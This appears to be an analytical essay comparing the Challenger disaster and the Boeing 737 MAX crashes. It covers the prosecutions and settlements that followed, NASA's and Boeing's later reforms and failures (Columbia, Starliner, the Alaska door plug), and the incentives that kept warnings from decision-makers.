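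Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff a year later that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA consider tolerating less risk before a fault is corrected if that fault has already caused a fatal crash.

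## What prosecutions and settlements revealed and what they closed

Prosecutors and plaintiffs can force a company to produce documents and make its staff testify under oath. But a company may withhold what it told its lawyers, a settlement usually ends a case before anyone testifies in public, and a prosecutor has to prove only the offence charged. After Challenger, the main legal claims ended without a trial over who was at fault. After the MAX crashes, the Justice Department obtained a signed confession from Boeing that covered only a small part of what the House Transportation Committee had found.

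### Morton Thiokol after Challenger

Morton Thiokol's contract set a $10 million penalty if a booster failure caused the loss of life or of a mission. In 1987 the company agreed to give up $10 million of its incentive fee, and in return NASA did not require it to admit legal liability. That was just over 1 per cent of the company's $800 million booster contract. A contested claim would probably have led to scrutiny of NASA's own waivers and flight reviews as well as the company's engineering, so both sides had reasons to avoid one.

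The government and Morton Thiokol settled with the families of four crew members for about $7.7 million in total, and the company paid roughly 60 per cent of it. The public learned the amounts only in 1988. The widow of Michael Smith, Challenger's pilot, sued instead. A judge dismissed her claim against the government because Smith had been on active duty in the Navy, and she settled with the company.

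Roger Boisjoly sued Morton Thiokol in 1987 over the damage to his career and reputation. He also sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue for fraud on the government's behalf. A federal judge in Utah dismissed his claims the following year. On the fraud claim, the judge treated the company's approval of the launch as an engineering judgement on which people could reasonably differ, not as a false statement of fact.

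The public lost little information through this, because the presidential commission had already questioned the people who made the launch decision, under oath and mostly in public, and had published their documents. No one questioned Boeing's senior managers that thoroughly in open court.

### The charge against Boeing

On 7 January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States. They also filed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), under which they would drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to its terms. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need for a new model. The group therefore based its training requirements for the MAX on incomplete and inaccurate information about MCAS.

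Prosecutors concluded that the misconduct was not pervasive, did not involve many employees and was not "facilitated by senior management". They also noted that other Boeing employees had told different FAA officials, who were responsible for airworthiness, about the wider use of MCAS. Partly for these reasons, they did not require an independent monitor.

Boeing was fined $243.6 million, the amount it estimated it had saved because the FAA did not require training in a full simulator. This is the closest the legal record comes to putting a dollar value on Boeing's promise to airlines. The figure shows what the deception was worth to the company, not that anyone in senior management ordered it.

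In the agreement, prosecutors also wrote that Boeing's response had "frustrated" their investigation for the first six months, and they gave the company only partial credit for cooperating. Andy Pasztor, who covered aviation safety for the Wall Street Journal, made the same complaint in WBUR's *The leaders behind the fall of Boeing*. Boeing could still withhold legally privileged material if it gave prosecutors a list of that material and could justify each claim.

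### The trial of Mark Forkner

In October 2021 a grand jury indicted Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737, who had asked the FAA in 2016 to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. He was the only person prosecutors charged over the MAX. Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed two of the six counts before trial. In March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, deliberated for less than two hours and acquitted Forkner of the other four, all for wire fraud.

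His central defence was that Boeing had made him a scapegoat for much broader failures. O'Connor, who also presided over the case against the company, wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) that the government agreed with the scapegoat theme. He reasoned that the facts the government had charged and Boeing had admitted were aimed at the company's culture. That view is hard to reconcile with the 2021 agreement, in which prosecutors blamed two pilots and cleared senior management of facilitating their conduct.

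Forkner's defence was at least plausible. The journalist Peter Robison told WBUR that Boeing had moved the staff who worked with customers in simulators to Miami, partly because of a cost dispute with its pilots in Seattle. So they were not working closely with the test pilots who found the low-speed handling problem that led Boeing to extend MCAS. If that separation helped keep technical pilots unaware of the change, the managers who arranged it share responsibility for what the FAA was not told.

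Boeing's admission still stood after Forkner's acquittal, since the company had promised not to dispute the facts, a promise Forkner had not made. But the outcome was odd, because Boeing had admitted to a conspiracy carried out by two employees, a jury had cleared the only one to stand trial, and nobody more senior had been charged.

### The families' challenge

Relatives of the dead had no say in the 2021 agreement. Higginson (2023) recounted in an appeal court order, *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, that a representative of families of the Ethiopian Airlines crash victims had asked the Justice Department for a meeting after news reports of an investigation. In February 2020 an official replied that the FBI had no criminal investigation into the crash and knew of no open case at the department. Prosecutors were investigating Boeing at the time, and the department later apologised for what it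 called an internal miscommunication.

The families went to court in December 2021 under the Crime Victims' Rights Act, which entitles victims to confer with prosecutors. The government at first argued that the people killed in the crashes were not victims of this crime, because the charge concerned deceiving the FAA. After a two-day hearing, O'Connor ruled in October 2022 that Boeing's conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed them.

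Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, set out the reasoning in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026): if Boeing had been candid with the FAA, pilots would have received training that would have prevented both crashes. That is easier to accept for Lion Air than for Ethiopian Airlines, whose crew already had a bulletin about the failure. Simulator practice might have helped that crew, but nobody can be sure it would have saved them.

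The ruling also affected how judges described the accidents. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a later decision in the same dispute, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit wrote that the crashes were "caused by pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes" to MCAS. Accident investigators had also blamed the design, but the charge before the court concerned only training, and courts tend to attribute an accident to the conduct charged.

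Because the families had won recognition as victims, Boeing was arraigned in public in January 2023 and pleaded not guilty. The families had also asked O'Connor to make the government hand over its documents on Boeing and the history of its negotiations with the company. He refused in February 2023 and ruled that he had no power to alter the agreement. That December, the appeal court agreed that judges could not rewrite such deals, but said he still had to protect the families' rights as the case continued.

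### Breach, a rejected plea and dismissal

On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term was due to end, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In May the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement. The stated breach was Boeing's failure to set up and enforce an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud, not the panel blowout, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

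Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty. The filing said senior executives had prioritized moving aircraft through the factories over reducing out-of-sequence work, which makes defects more likely, The Edge Malaysia reported. This criticism concerned how Boeing built aircraft, but Boeing would still have pleaded guilty to the charge from 2021.

O'Connor rejected the plea on 5 December 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that he was concerned diversity policies could make race a factor in choosing the monitor who would oversee Boeing. He also objected that Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice. Neither objection concerned the causes of the crashes, but the ruling meant the case was again headed for trial.

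That trial never took place. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), signed on 29 May, prosecutors promised to seek dismissal of the charge. Boeing again admitted the facts, accepted that they amounted to a crime and agreed not to contradict them in public or in other lawsuits. It also agreed to hire a compliance consultant, report to prosecutors for two years and arrange for its directors to meet any families who wanted to attend.

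In describing the offence, prosecutors now wrote that Boeing had acted "through its employees". Their reasons for the deal no longer included the finding that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct, but the prosecutors made no new finding about what senior managers had done.

O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, although he agreed with the families that the deal did not secure the accountability needed to protect passengers. Under the appeal court's precedents, he could not substitute his judgement for the prosecutors', and he found that they had not acted in bad faith.

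On 31 March 2026 the appeal court turned down the families' last two petitions. It ruled that their complaint about the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had already released the government from that agreement. It also ruled that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately in 2025, and that the victims' rights law gave the court no power to review the merits of the dismissal. Cassell called this a "bait-and-switch", because the same court had told the families in 2023 that they were asking too early. The court denied a rehearing on 22 May, issued an amended opinion, and formally closed the matter on 18 June.

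### What Boeing agreed to pay

| Agreement | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $243.6 million | Fine, at the bottom of the guideline range |
| 2021 | $1.77 billion | Compensation to airlines for the grounding |
| 2021 | $500 million | Compensation to victims' families |
| 2025 | $243.6 million | Further fine, bringing the total to the legal maximum of $487.2 million |
| 2025 | $444.5 million | Second fund for victims' families |
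| 2025 | At least $455 million | Boeing's own compliance, quality and safety programmes |

The headline totals of $2.5 billion in 2021 and $1.1 billion in 2025 overstate the punishment. About 70 per cent of the 2021 total was for airlines, and Boeing could count what it had already paid them. The 2025 total includes $455 million that Boeing spends on its own compliance. Boeing first accepted that figure in its 2024 plea deal. According to the filing, it was 75 per cent more than the company had planned to spend on compliance, which implies an increase of about $195 million.

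The $444.5 million fund gives each victim's estate an equal share of about $1.28 million. Boeing had to deposit the money within days of signing, but nobody could be paid until a final order dismissed the charge. *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 1 September 2026 that payments were about to start, citing a law firm with 93 clients connected to the crashes. Boeing may not use a payment from the fund to block a family's other claims.

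### The decisions outside the charge

The House committee had blamed Boeing's design decisions, commercial pressure, weak FAA oversight, and concealment. The criminal charge covered only what Boeing's technical pilots concealed from the FAA's training specialists.

The court in the criminal case therefore never examined why MCAS relied on one sensor, why Teal and Leverkuhn approved the more powerful version without a new safety analysis, or why the 10-second test result apparently never reached the FAA. The charge also didn't cover the decision by Boeing and the FAA to keep the aircraft flying after the Lion Air crash.

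In *Boeing 737 MAX*, a study of the company's leadership, Larcker and Tayan begin their account even earlier, with senior executives' decision to modify the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. A poor commercial decision is not a crime, so prosecutors had good reason not to pursue it. But people are mistaken when they treat a settlement about one offence as a full account of the disaster.

### Would a trial have revealed more?

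Prosecutors defended the 2025 deal on the grounds that its benefits were certain and immediate. It secured the maximum fine, more money for the families and improvements to Boeing's compliance programme, whereas a trial might have ended in acquittal, as Forkner's had. Some families supported the deal, and a lawyer for more than 60 of them told the court that prosecutors had consulted them reasonably.

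The families who objected thought the payments let Boeing buy its way out of a conviction. They also objected that Boeing would choose its own compliance consultant, although prosecutors had earlier insisted on an independent monitor. O'Connor found the monitoring argument persuasive. He also called the claimed risk of losing at trial "unserious", because the government held a confession signed by Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer.

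He was probably right about the risk. But the same confession makes it less likely that a trial would have exposed decisions at the top of the company, as the families hoped. Boeing was bound not to dispute the facts, so prosecutors could have proved most of their case by reading out its admissions, and would have had little need to call the executives who had approved the design. A conviction would have mattered in itself, and a contested sentencing might have revealed more, but a full public examination of how MCAS developed would have required a broader charge.

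The settlements closed off access to the evidence prosecutors had collected over two years. Boeing's admissions are public, but O'Connor's refusal in 2023 means the families cannot check the documents behind those admissions or see what prosecutors learned about senior managers before clearing them of facilitating the deception.

### The civil cases

A shareholder lawsuit revealed more about Boeing's board than the prosecutors' published account did. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect some company records, and a group of them used Boeing's to sue its directors. In September 2021 a Delaware judge let the main claim proceed. Her opinion made public that, before the crashes, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss the subject. She was deciding whether the allegations, if true, justified a trial, so these were not findings after hearing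 both sides. The case settled two months later for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing, so the directors never had to answer the allegations at trial.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, did penalise a senior executive. In September 2022 Boeing's former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million and the company paid $200 million. The commission found that after the Lion Air crash he and Boeing had assured the public that the MAX was safe although they knew MCAS posed a continuing safety problem. Both settled without admitting or denying the findings. The findings concerned those assurances, not how Boeing had designed the aircraft.

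Larcker and Tayan write that legal and financial concerns limited what Muilenburg could say publicly. He expressed sorrow for the deaths but maintained that there had been no "technical slip or gap" in the design or certification. A chief executive facing hundreds of claims has an obvious reason not to volunteer that his company got something wrong, though fear of liability can't fully explain the statement, since he could have said less.

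In November 2021, Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian Airlines crash in an agreement with most of the families suing it in Chicago. The families could claim compensation without proving fault, and in return they gave up punitive damages, the extra sums a jury may award to punish misconduct. This helped relatives who faced years of litigation, but it left juries to decide only how much to award, so lawyers had much less reason to question Boeing's engineers and executives in open court.

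Most claims then settled privately. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* called the third jury trial the "most evidence-packed" yet, but the family was asking the jury for damages. In August 2026, CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* reported the award to relatives of an Irish-born United Nations employee.

Airlines that bought the MAX have a different incentive, because they may have to prove what Boeing knew when it sold them the aircraft. Subsidiaries of Norwegian Air allege that Boeing misled them about the plane's safety. According to Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case*, they asked a federal judge in Washington state to order testimony from a former Boeing executive. They say the executive knows what top leaders were told while Boeing was developing the MAX.

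## Whether NASA, Boeing and the FAA changed

NASA redesigned the booster joint after Challenger, and Boeing rewrote MCAS after the two MAX crashes. Both repairs have held. Whether the organisations changed is harder to judge. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle and crew to a fault it had seen on many earlier flights, and in January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX because the plane had left Boeing's factory without four bolts.

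| What inquiries recommended | What the organisation did | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign the booster joint | NASA limited the joint's movement and added a seal, new insulation and heaters. | No field joint failed in 110 flights. |
| Give NASA an independent safety office with direct authority | NASA created the office but left safety staff dependent on the programmes for money. | The inquiry into the 2003 accident found the office too weak. |
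| Strengthen central control of the shuttle programme | NASA moved control to headquarters, then back to Houston in 1996. | Columbia was lost seven years later. |
| Stop relying on one sensor and on fast pilots | Boeing made MCAS compare two sensors and activate once. | No later crash has involved MCAS. |
| Involve the FAA more closely in delegated work | Congress tightened the rules in December 2020. | The FAA first applied the full law to an airliner in October 2026. |

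### The rebuilt joint

The first of the presidential commission's nine recommendations was to redesign the joint. In the new version, a metal lip on the upper segment hooked over the inner wall of the slot below it, so the joint could open much less under pressure. The lip also held a third O-ring. A rubber flap, which the motor's pressure pushed shut, replaced the putty, and heaters kept the joint at about 75°F.

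Shuttles flew 110 more missions with the new joint. Each flight used six field joints, and none of the 660 failed. If the risk had stayed at one loss in 25 flights, the chance of 110 flights without a joint failure would have been about 1 per cent. One accident is weak evidence for a failure rate, but the damage found on earlier flights also suggests that the old joint was much riskier than the new one.

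An incident in 1996 suggests that people's habits had changed too, at least with the joint. After mission STS-78, engineers found that hot gas had passed through the new insulation and reached the first seal, but had not got past it. They suspected a new adhesive and cleaning fluid, which the programme had adopted for environmental reasons. NASA replaced the next shuttle's boosters with a set assembled using the old adhesive. In 1984, the agency had seen worse damage and required no remedy. However, the joint was the one part of the shuttle that nobody at NASA could ignore after Challenger, so the incident is weaker evidence of how the agency treated everything else.

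### The new safety office

The commission wanted a safety office whose head reported directly to NASA's administrator and had direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA set up an office within weeks of the commission's report. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the second shuttle disaster, found that the office had never met the commission's intent. Its head lacked direct authority over safety staff at NASA's centres, who depended for funding on the programmes they were supposed to check.

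Another reform worked for a while before NASA reversed it. The commission had complained that project managers felt more accountable to their own centres than to the shuttle programme, so NASA moved control of the programme to headquarters. In 1996 the administrator, Daniel Goldin, moved it back to the Johnson Space Center in Houston. Bryan O'Connor, the shuttle's director in Washington, saw this as a return to the pre-Challenger arrangement and resigned. The shuttle workforce also shrank by about 40 per cent between 1993 and 2002.

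### Columbia

Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a briefcase-sized piece of insulating foam came off the external tank and struck the left wing, making a hole. On 1 February, as the shuttle returned to Earth, hot gas entered through the hole and it broke up, killing all seven people on board.

NASA's specifications did not allow the tank to shed anything that might hit the orbiter. The board found that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the 79 missions with usable pictures. It had come off the same part of the tank on at least six earlier flights. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a piece from there dented a booster. If managers had classed this as an in-flight anomaly, they would have had to deal with it before flying again. Instead, they asked for a study and let its deadline slip until after Columbia's launch.

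While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing from military cameras or satellites. Managers did not pursue the requests and cancelled one that had already reached the Defense Department. According to the board, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe. Robert Lund of Morton Thiokol had described the call on the night before Challenger's launch in almost the same terms.

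The board concluded that "the causes of the institutional failure responsible for Challenger have not been fixed". Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster* described the lessons of 1986 as "undone over time", using the board's phrase. The phrase fits the 1996 decision better than it fits the safety office, which the board thought had been too weak from the beginning.

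Diane Vaughan, whose theory of the Challenger launch appears earlier, worked with the board and helped write the chapter comparing the two accidents, so the comparison is not an independent test of her theory. But the strongest parts of the board's case, which are the foam record, the missing anomaly report and the cancelled request for pictures, don't depend on her interpretation. The accidents also differed in an important way. In 1986 the specialists recommended against launching, whereas in 2003 the engineers did not know how badly the foam had damaged the wing, and managers passed up the chance to find out.

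The shuttle flew 87 missions between the two accidents. If the risk of losing a shuttle had stayed at 1 in 25 per flight, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row would have been about 3 per cent, so flying probably did become safer. But it could still have been very dangerous, because at a risk of 1 in 50 the chance would have been about one in six. NASA's managers could not learn much about their own organisation from 87 safe flights.

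The board made 29 recommendations, 15 of which NASA had to meet before the next launch. It had "no confidence" that vigilance after an accident would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years, Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. NASA created an engineering and safety centre outside the shuttle programme and began inspecting the heat shield in orbit. An outside task group judged that the agency had fully met 12 of the 15 recommendations when it resumed flights in July 2005. A large piece of foam came off the tank during that flight and missed the orbiter. NASA then waited almost a year before launching another shuttle.

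That pause was a real change from 2002. NASA flew the shuttle 22 times after Columbia without another loss and retired it in 2011. That was too soon to show whether the new habits would have lasted after the people who remembered the accident had left.

### How quickly organisations forget

Researchers have tried to measure this kind of forgetting, mostly in settings where they can count output or failures over many years. The study closest to NASA's case is *Failing to Learn?* (2010), in which Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai compared how organisations that launch rockets into orbit performed after successes and after failures. They found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and more from large failures than from small ones. Knowledge gained from failure also faded more slowly than knowledge gained from success. These findings are more encouraging for an agency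 that has just had a disaster than for one that has had 87 successes since.

Estimates of how fast organisations lose knowledge vary widely. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) studied shipyards that built cargo ships in the Second World War. They modelled each yard's output as depending on its accumulated experience, which could lose value over time. Their estimates implied that only about 3 per cent of a yard's know-how would survive a year without further production. In *Learning and Forgetting*, C. Lanier Benkard (2000) applied a similar method to the labour hours Lockheed needed for each L-1011 airliner. He estimated a loss of about 4 per cent a month, which leaves 61 per cent after a year.

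Both studies measured how efficiently people built things, so their rates can't be applied directly to safety. A worker's skill at fitting a part can be lost when the worker leaves, but a heater installed on a booster joint stays there. This difference may explain why NASA's hardware repairs lasted so much longer than its changes to management. It does not explain the safety office, because NASA never fully put that arrangement in place and so could not have forgotten it.

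In *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (2004), Pamela Haunschild and Mooweon Rhee compared recalls that carmakers started themselves with recalls that the government forced on them. Carmakers had fewer forced recalls later if their earlier recalls had been voluntary. This does not prove that compulsion prevents learning, because carmakers that volunteer may simply be better run. It is a reason to examine what Boeing did when it had a choice, as well as how it complied with a new law.

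### Starliner

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station, so its first crewed flight tested both organisations. The capsule launched on 5 June 2024 for a planned stay of eight to 14 days. Thrusters failed as it approached the station, and for a time it could not manoeuvre fully. The crew regained control and docked. NASA brought the capsule back empty after 93 days in space, and its two astronauts returned on a SpaceX craft in March 2025.

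NASA released the findings of an independent investigation on 19 February 2026 and put the flight in its most serious class of mishap. The investigators blamed hardware failures, gaps in testing, poor leadership and cultural breakdown. NASA admitted that its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. NASASpaceflight (2026) reported further findings that the programme had let the propulsion system operate outside its qualified limits and that nobody had fully understood the thruster trouble on the earlier uncrewed flights. More than 30 scheduled launch attempts had added to the pressure.

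NASA also flew again with O-ring and foam faults that earlier flights had revealed but engineers had not explained. The agency's head, Jared Isaacman, said the most troubling failure was in "decision making and leadership", according to Michigan Public (2026). He had flown twice in capsules made by SpaceX, Boeing's competitor, and he was criticising decisions from before his time. But the investigators had finished in November 2025, before he took over, so their conclusions did not originate with him.

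The flight also provides some evidence of improvement. Boeing was confident that Starliner could bring the astronauts home, but NASA chose the more cautious option, which it had not done on the eve of the Challenger launch. The investigators still found serious fault with how the two organisations had argued about the decision.

Outsiders cannot check all of this because the 312-page report has significant redactions, some made at Boeing's direction, according to The Space Review. In a statement printed in SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*, Boeing said it had already made "significant cultural changes" in the Starliner team. The technical root cause of the thruster failures was still unknown when NASA published the report.

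### MCAS and the law of 2020

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 with new MCAS software. It also required every MAX pilot to train in a simulator, which Boeing had promised airlines for years they could avoid. The MAX had crashed twice in its first two years of service, but a much larger fleet has since flown for six years without another crash involving MCAS, which is strong evidence that the repair works.

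The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, covers more than the software. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and changes to them. The FAA must approve the individual Boeing employees who act on its behalf, and company managers commit an offence if they interfere with them. The FAA may not delegate findings about certain critical new features until it has checked the assumptions behind them, including those about how pilots will react. These rules address the main weaknesses that let MCAS through certification, and would have required Boeing to tell the FAA that it had extended the software to low speeds.

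A year later the Senate Commerce Committee's staff published the accounts of seven whistleblowers from Boeing, the FAA and elsewhere in the industry. They described engineers under pressure to approve work and FAA managers who overruled their own specialists. Much of this happened before the law passed or in its first months, so the 2021 report did more to confirm the earlier findings than to show whether the law was working.

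An expert panel required by law provided a better test of whether Boeing had changed, because it examined the company in 2023. It conducted more than 250 interviews and published 27 findings in February 2024. Boeing had changed the reporting lines of the employees who act for the FAA, which made it harder for managers to punish them. The panel thought retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions about pay and layoffs. It also found that senior managers and the rest of the workforce saw the company's safety culture very differently.

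Boeing's own choices in this period were mixed. The engine housings of the MAX 7, the smallest version, could overheat and break apart if pilots left the anti-icing system on in dry air. Boeing asked the FAA to certify the aircraft before it had a permanent fix, once again relying on pilots to respond promptly to a known hazard, this time by switching the system off within five minutes. It withdrew the request in January 2024, after the panel blowout, while several senators were objecting to it. But Boeing had disclosed this hazard, whereas it had not disclosed its 10-second MCAS test.

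Congress also loosened one requirement of the 2020 law, which had barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 without a modern crew-alerting system. The 737 lacks such a system. When the MAX 7 and MAX 10 missed the deadline, lawmakers exempted them but required two smaller improvements: better protection against false angle-of-attack readings, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

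### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug (a panel filling an unused exit) blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon, with 177 people on board. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair and closed it without refitting four bolts. Michigan Public (2025) reported from the NTSB's hearing that any one of the bolts could have kept the plug in place.

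The workers who normally handled door plugs were not on shift when someone closed the one that later blew out. Nobody had recorded the work, so no inspector knew to check it, according to NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*. After 17 months, investigators still could not say who had closed the plug.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to adequately train, guide and oversee its factory workers. It also blamed the FAA, whose audits had not made Boeing correct repeated breaches of its procedure for removing parts. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the deficiencies "should have been evident" to both Boeing and the FAA, according to CBS News.

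This accident is evidence against any claim that Boeing had become generally more careful, or the FAA generally more watchful, in the five years after the crashes. It does not show that the 2020 law failed, because that law mainly concerns how the FAA approves designs, and the door plug's design was safe when workers installed it properly.

An FAA penalty gives more direct evidence about the law's ban on the kind of pressure that Boeing's 2016 survey had revealed. The agency found that between September 2023 and February 2024, after one of Boeing's authorised representatives had determined that a 737 MAX did not meet the standards, a Boeing employee pressed the representative to sign it off so that the company could deliver it on schedule. The FAA proposed a fine of $3.1 million for this and hundreds of quality violations. Boeing paid it without public notice, according to *Boeing’s $3.1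 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026).

### Oversight in 2026

The FAA certified the two delayed versions of the MAX in 2026, the MAX 7 in the third quarter (Boeing, 2026) and the MAX 10 on 20 October. According to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026), the MAX 10 was the first airliner to go through the law's full requirements for safety assessments and for studying how crews behave. Boeing made nearly 1,000 test flights. The approval also triggered the deadlines for the improvements that Congress had accepted in 2022. Newly built 737s must have them from October 2027 and existing MAXs by October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash.

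The MAX 10's long certification is decent evidence that the FAA no longer approves new versions of the MAX on Boeing's timetable, but it doesn't yet show that the agency would catch another problem like MCAS. Outsiders know of no comparable problem in the MAX 10, and the announcement would not reveal a hidden one.

At the same time, the FAA has been returning certification work to Boeing. The agency had itself issued the final airworthiness certificate for every MAX since 2019 and every 787 since 2022. From September 2025, its inspectors and Boeing's representatives alternated weeks. Funk (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, that the FAA returned the whole job to Boeing in July 2026 because both sides had been reaching similar findings.

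Taking turns was a sensible way to compare the two sets of inspectors, but it tested only the last check before delivery. When the Alaska Airlines aircraft left the factory in 2023, the FAA was issuing every MAX's certificate, and its inspectors also missed the absent bolts because the cabin wall already covered the place where they belonged. The FAA's argument that its inspectors can now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production is therefore stronger than it sounds, if they actually do so.

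The agency has also raised the limit it put on MAX production after the blowout, from 38 aircraft a month to 47. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said in October that the company would not reach 47 until early 2027 and would "stay disciplined", according to KSL's *Boeing share price plummets with slower 737 production* (2026). The shares fell 9.5 per cent in early trading on the news. Accepting a slower schedule despite investors' reaction might be a sign of change, because Boeing's earlier quality problems came from speeding up too quickly. However, Boeing had also been unable to make wings fast enough, so it may not have had much choice. A better test will come when the factory can build aircraft faster than Boeing can check their quality. Boeing plans to build 52 a month in the second half of 2027, EconoTimes' *Boeing Delays Stable 737 Output at 47 a Month Into 2027* (2026) reported.

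Record-keeping was still a problem in November 2026. According to *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records* (Ryan, 2026), the FAA ordered inspections of 787s because records of some production checks were missing, which raised the possibility that lightning could ignite a fuel tank. Missing paperwork also kept inspectors away from the Alaska door plug. The FAA acted on the 787 records before anyone was hurt, but its order doesn't establish that Boeing's current practice is poor, since an airliner's production records can be years old.

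The Department of Transportation's inspector general is not yet satisfied with the FAA. In October 2024 his office published *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues Are Not Effective*, which found, among other things, that FAA inspectors did not make sure suppliers had checked the first example of each new part. On 20 November 2026 the office announced another audit, covering how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers at home and abroad. The office had last audited the oversight of suppliers in 2008, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026). The auditors will also examine the FAA's newly revised method of deciding which manufacturers pose the most risk, according to the German trade site airliners.de in *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing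 untersuchen*. The FAA gave Boeing back its authority over airworthiness certificates four months before the audit began.

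## Which incentives hid the causes in both cases

In 1977, more than eight years before the booster joint failed on Challenger, NASA engineer Leon Ray said that leaving it unchanged was unacceptable. Almost six years before the Lion Air crash, a Boeing test pilot reacted slowly to a false MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". Both warnings stayed in the files, and both vehicles went into service with the weakness uncorrected.

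The table lists six ways people or rules might have kept such knowledge from those who needed it, before the accidents or during the inquiries.

| What blocked the cause | Challenger | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the inquiry by those under inquiry | NASA did most of the laboratory work, and Mulloy explained the joint to the commission until mid-February. | Boeing and the FAA advised both crash investigations. The FAA also convened the panel that reviewed its own work. |
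| Information lost between levels | Marshall cut an 18-page analysis that named temperature to one chart that did not. | At least four Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of the 10-second test. There is no evidence that any of them told the agency. |
| Commercial or schedule cost of bad news | Morton Thiokol's contract was up for renewal, but no document from the night of the call mentions it. | Boeing staff recorded in 2013 that presenting MCAS as new might mean more certification and training work. |
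| Penalties for speaking | Morton Thiokol demoted McDonald after he spoke out. There is no evidence of a penalty before the launch. | In a 2016 survey, 29 per cent of Boeing's representatives who replied feared consequences if they reported pressure. There is no evidence linking this to MCAS. |
| Silence justified by a pending investigation | Rogers put off public discussion of the cold until the commission had questioned Morton Thiokol's witnesses in private. | Boeing's chief executive argued against a US grounding because the cause was still unclear. |
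| Blame that stops at the lowest level | None. The commission blamed managers, not engineers or launch-site workers. | Prosecutors charged one technical pilot and nobody above him. Some politicians blamed the crews. |

The best-documented mechanism in both cases is the loss of information between levels, which did not require anyone to hide anything. Mulloy treated the argument on the eve of the launch as a matter his own level had resolved. Boeing's representatives had to try to settle a doubt inside the company before taking it to the FAA. The best-documented incentive in both organisations was to settle problems locally, because people who did so could keep to the usual procedure, while those who took a problem higher had to support their concern with proof and risked delaying the programme.

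Hopkins (2025) traces the MAX crashes to a shift in Boeing's priorities in the late 20th century, from passenger safety to shareholder returns. The blog Pelican Crossing (2022) dates Boeing's decline to its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, drawing on a documentary in which John Barnett, a former Boeing quality manager, describes the new bosses' message as "Everything you've learned for 30 years is now wrong". That history may explain why Boeing cared so much about the cost of training, but it can't explain both disasters, because NASA had no shareholders and lost information in much the same way.

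According to the Australian Institute of Health and Safety's *How Boeing’s organisational failures contributed to 737 MAX crashes* (2024), Hopkins also considers many of the findings of the FAA's expert panel on Boeing equally applicable to other industries. One of these findings was that Boeing had put the elements of a safety culture into practice in an "inadequate and confusing" way.

There is less evidence that people were punished for speaking up than popular accounts of either disaster suggest. People can stay silent out of fear even if no one is punished, and Brian Russell thought he had done so when the call resumed. But courage was not enough to change the outcome, since Boisjoly argued at length that night and lost.

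Uncertainty about the cause was a poor reason for silence in Boeing's case. *The ethical failures behind the Boeing disasters* (Blog of the APA, 2019) reports that Dennis Muilenburg called President Trump before the United States grounded the MAX to say that there was no need to. He reasoned that it was too early to act because nobody yet knew what had caused the crashes. But a regulator can stop flights temporarily on much weaker evidence than investigators need to name a cause. Rogers had a better excuse for waiting, because the shuttle was already grounded and nobody was in danger while the commission prepared.

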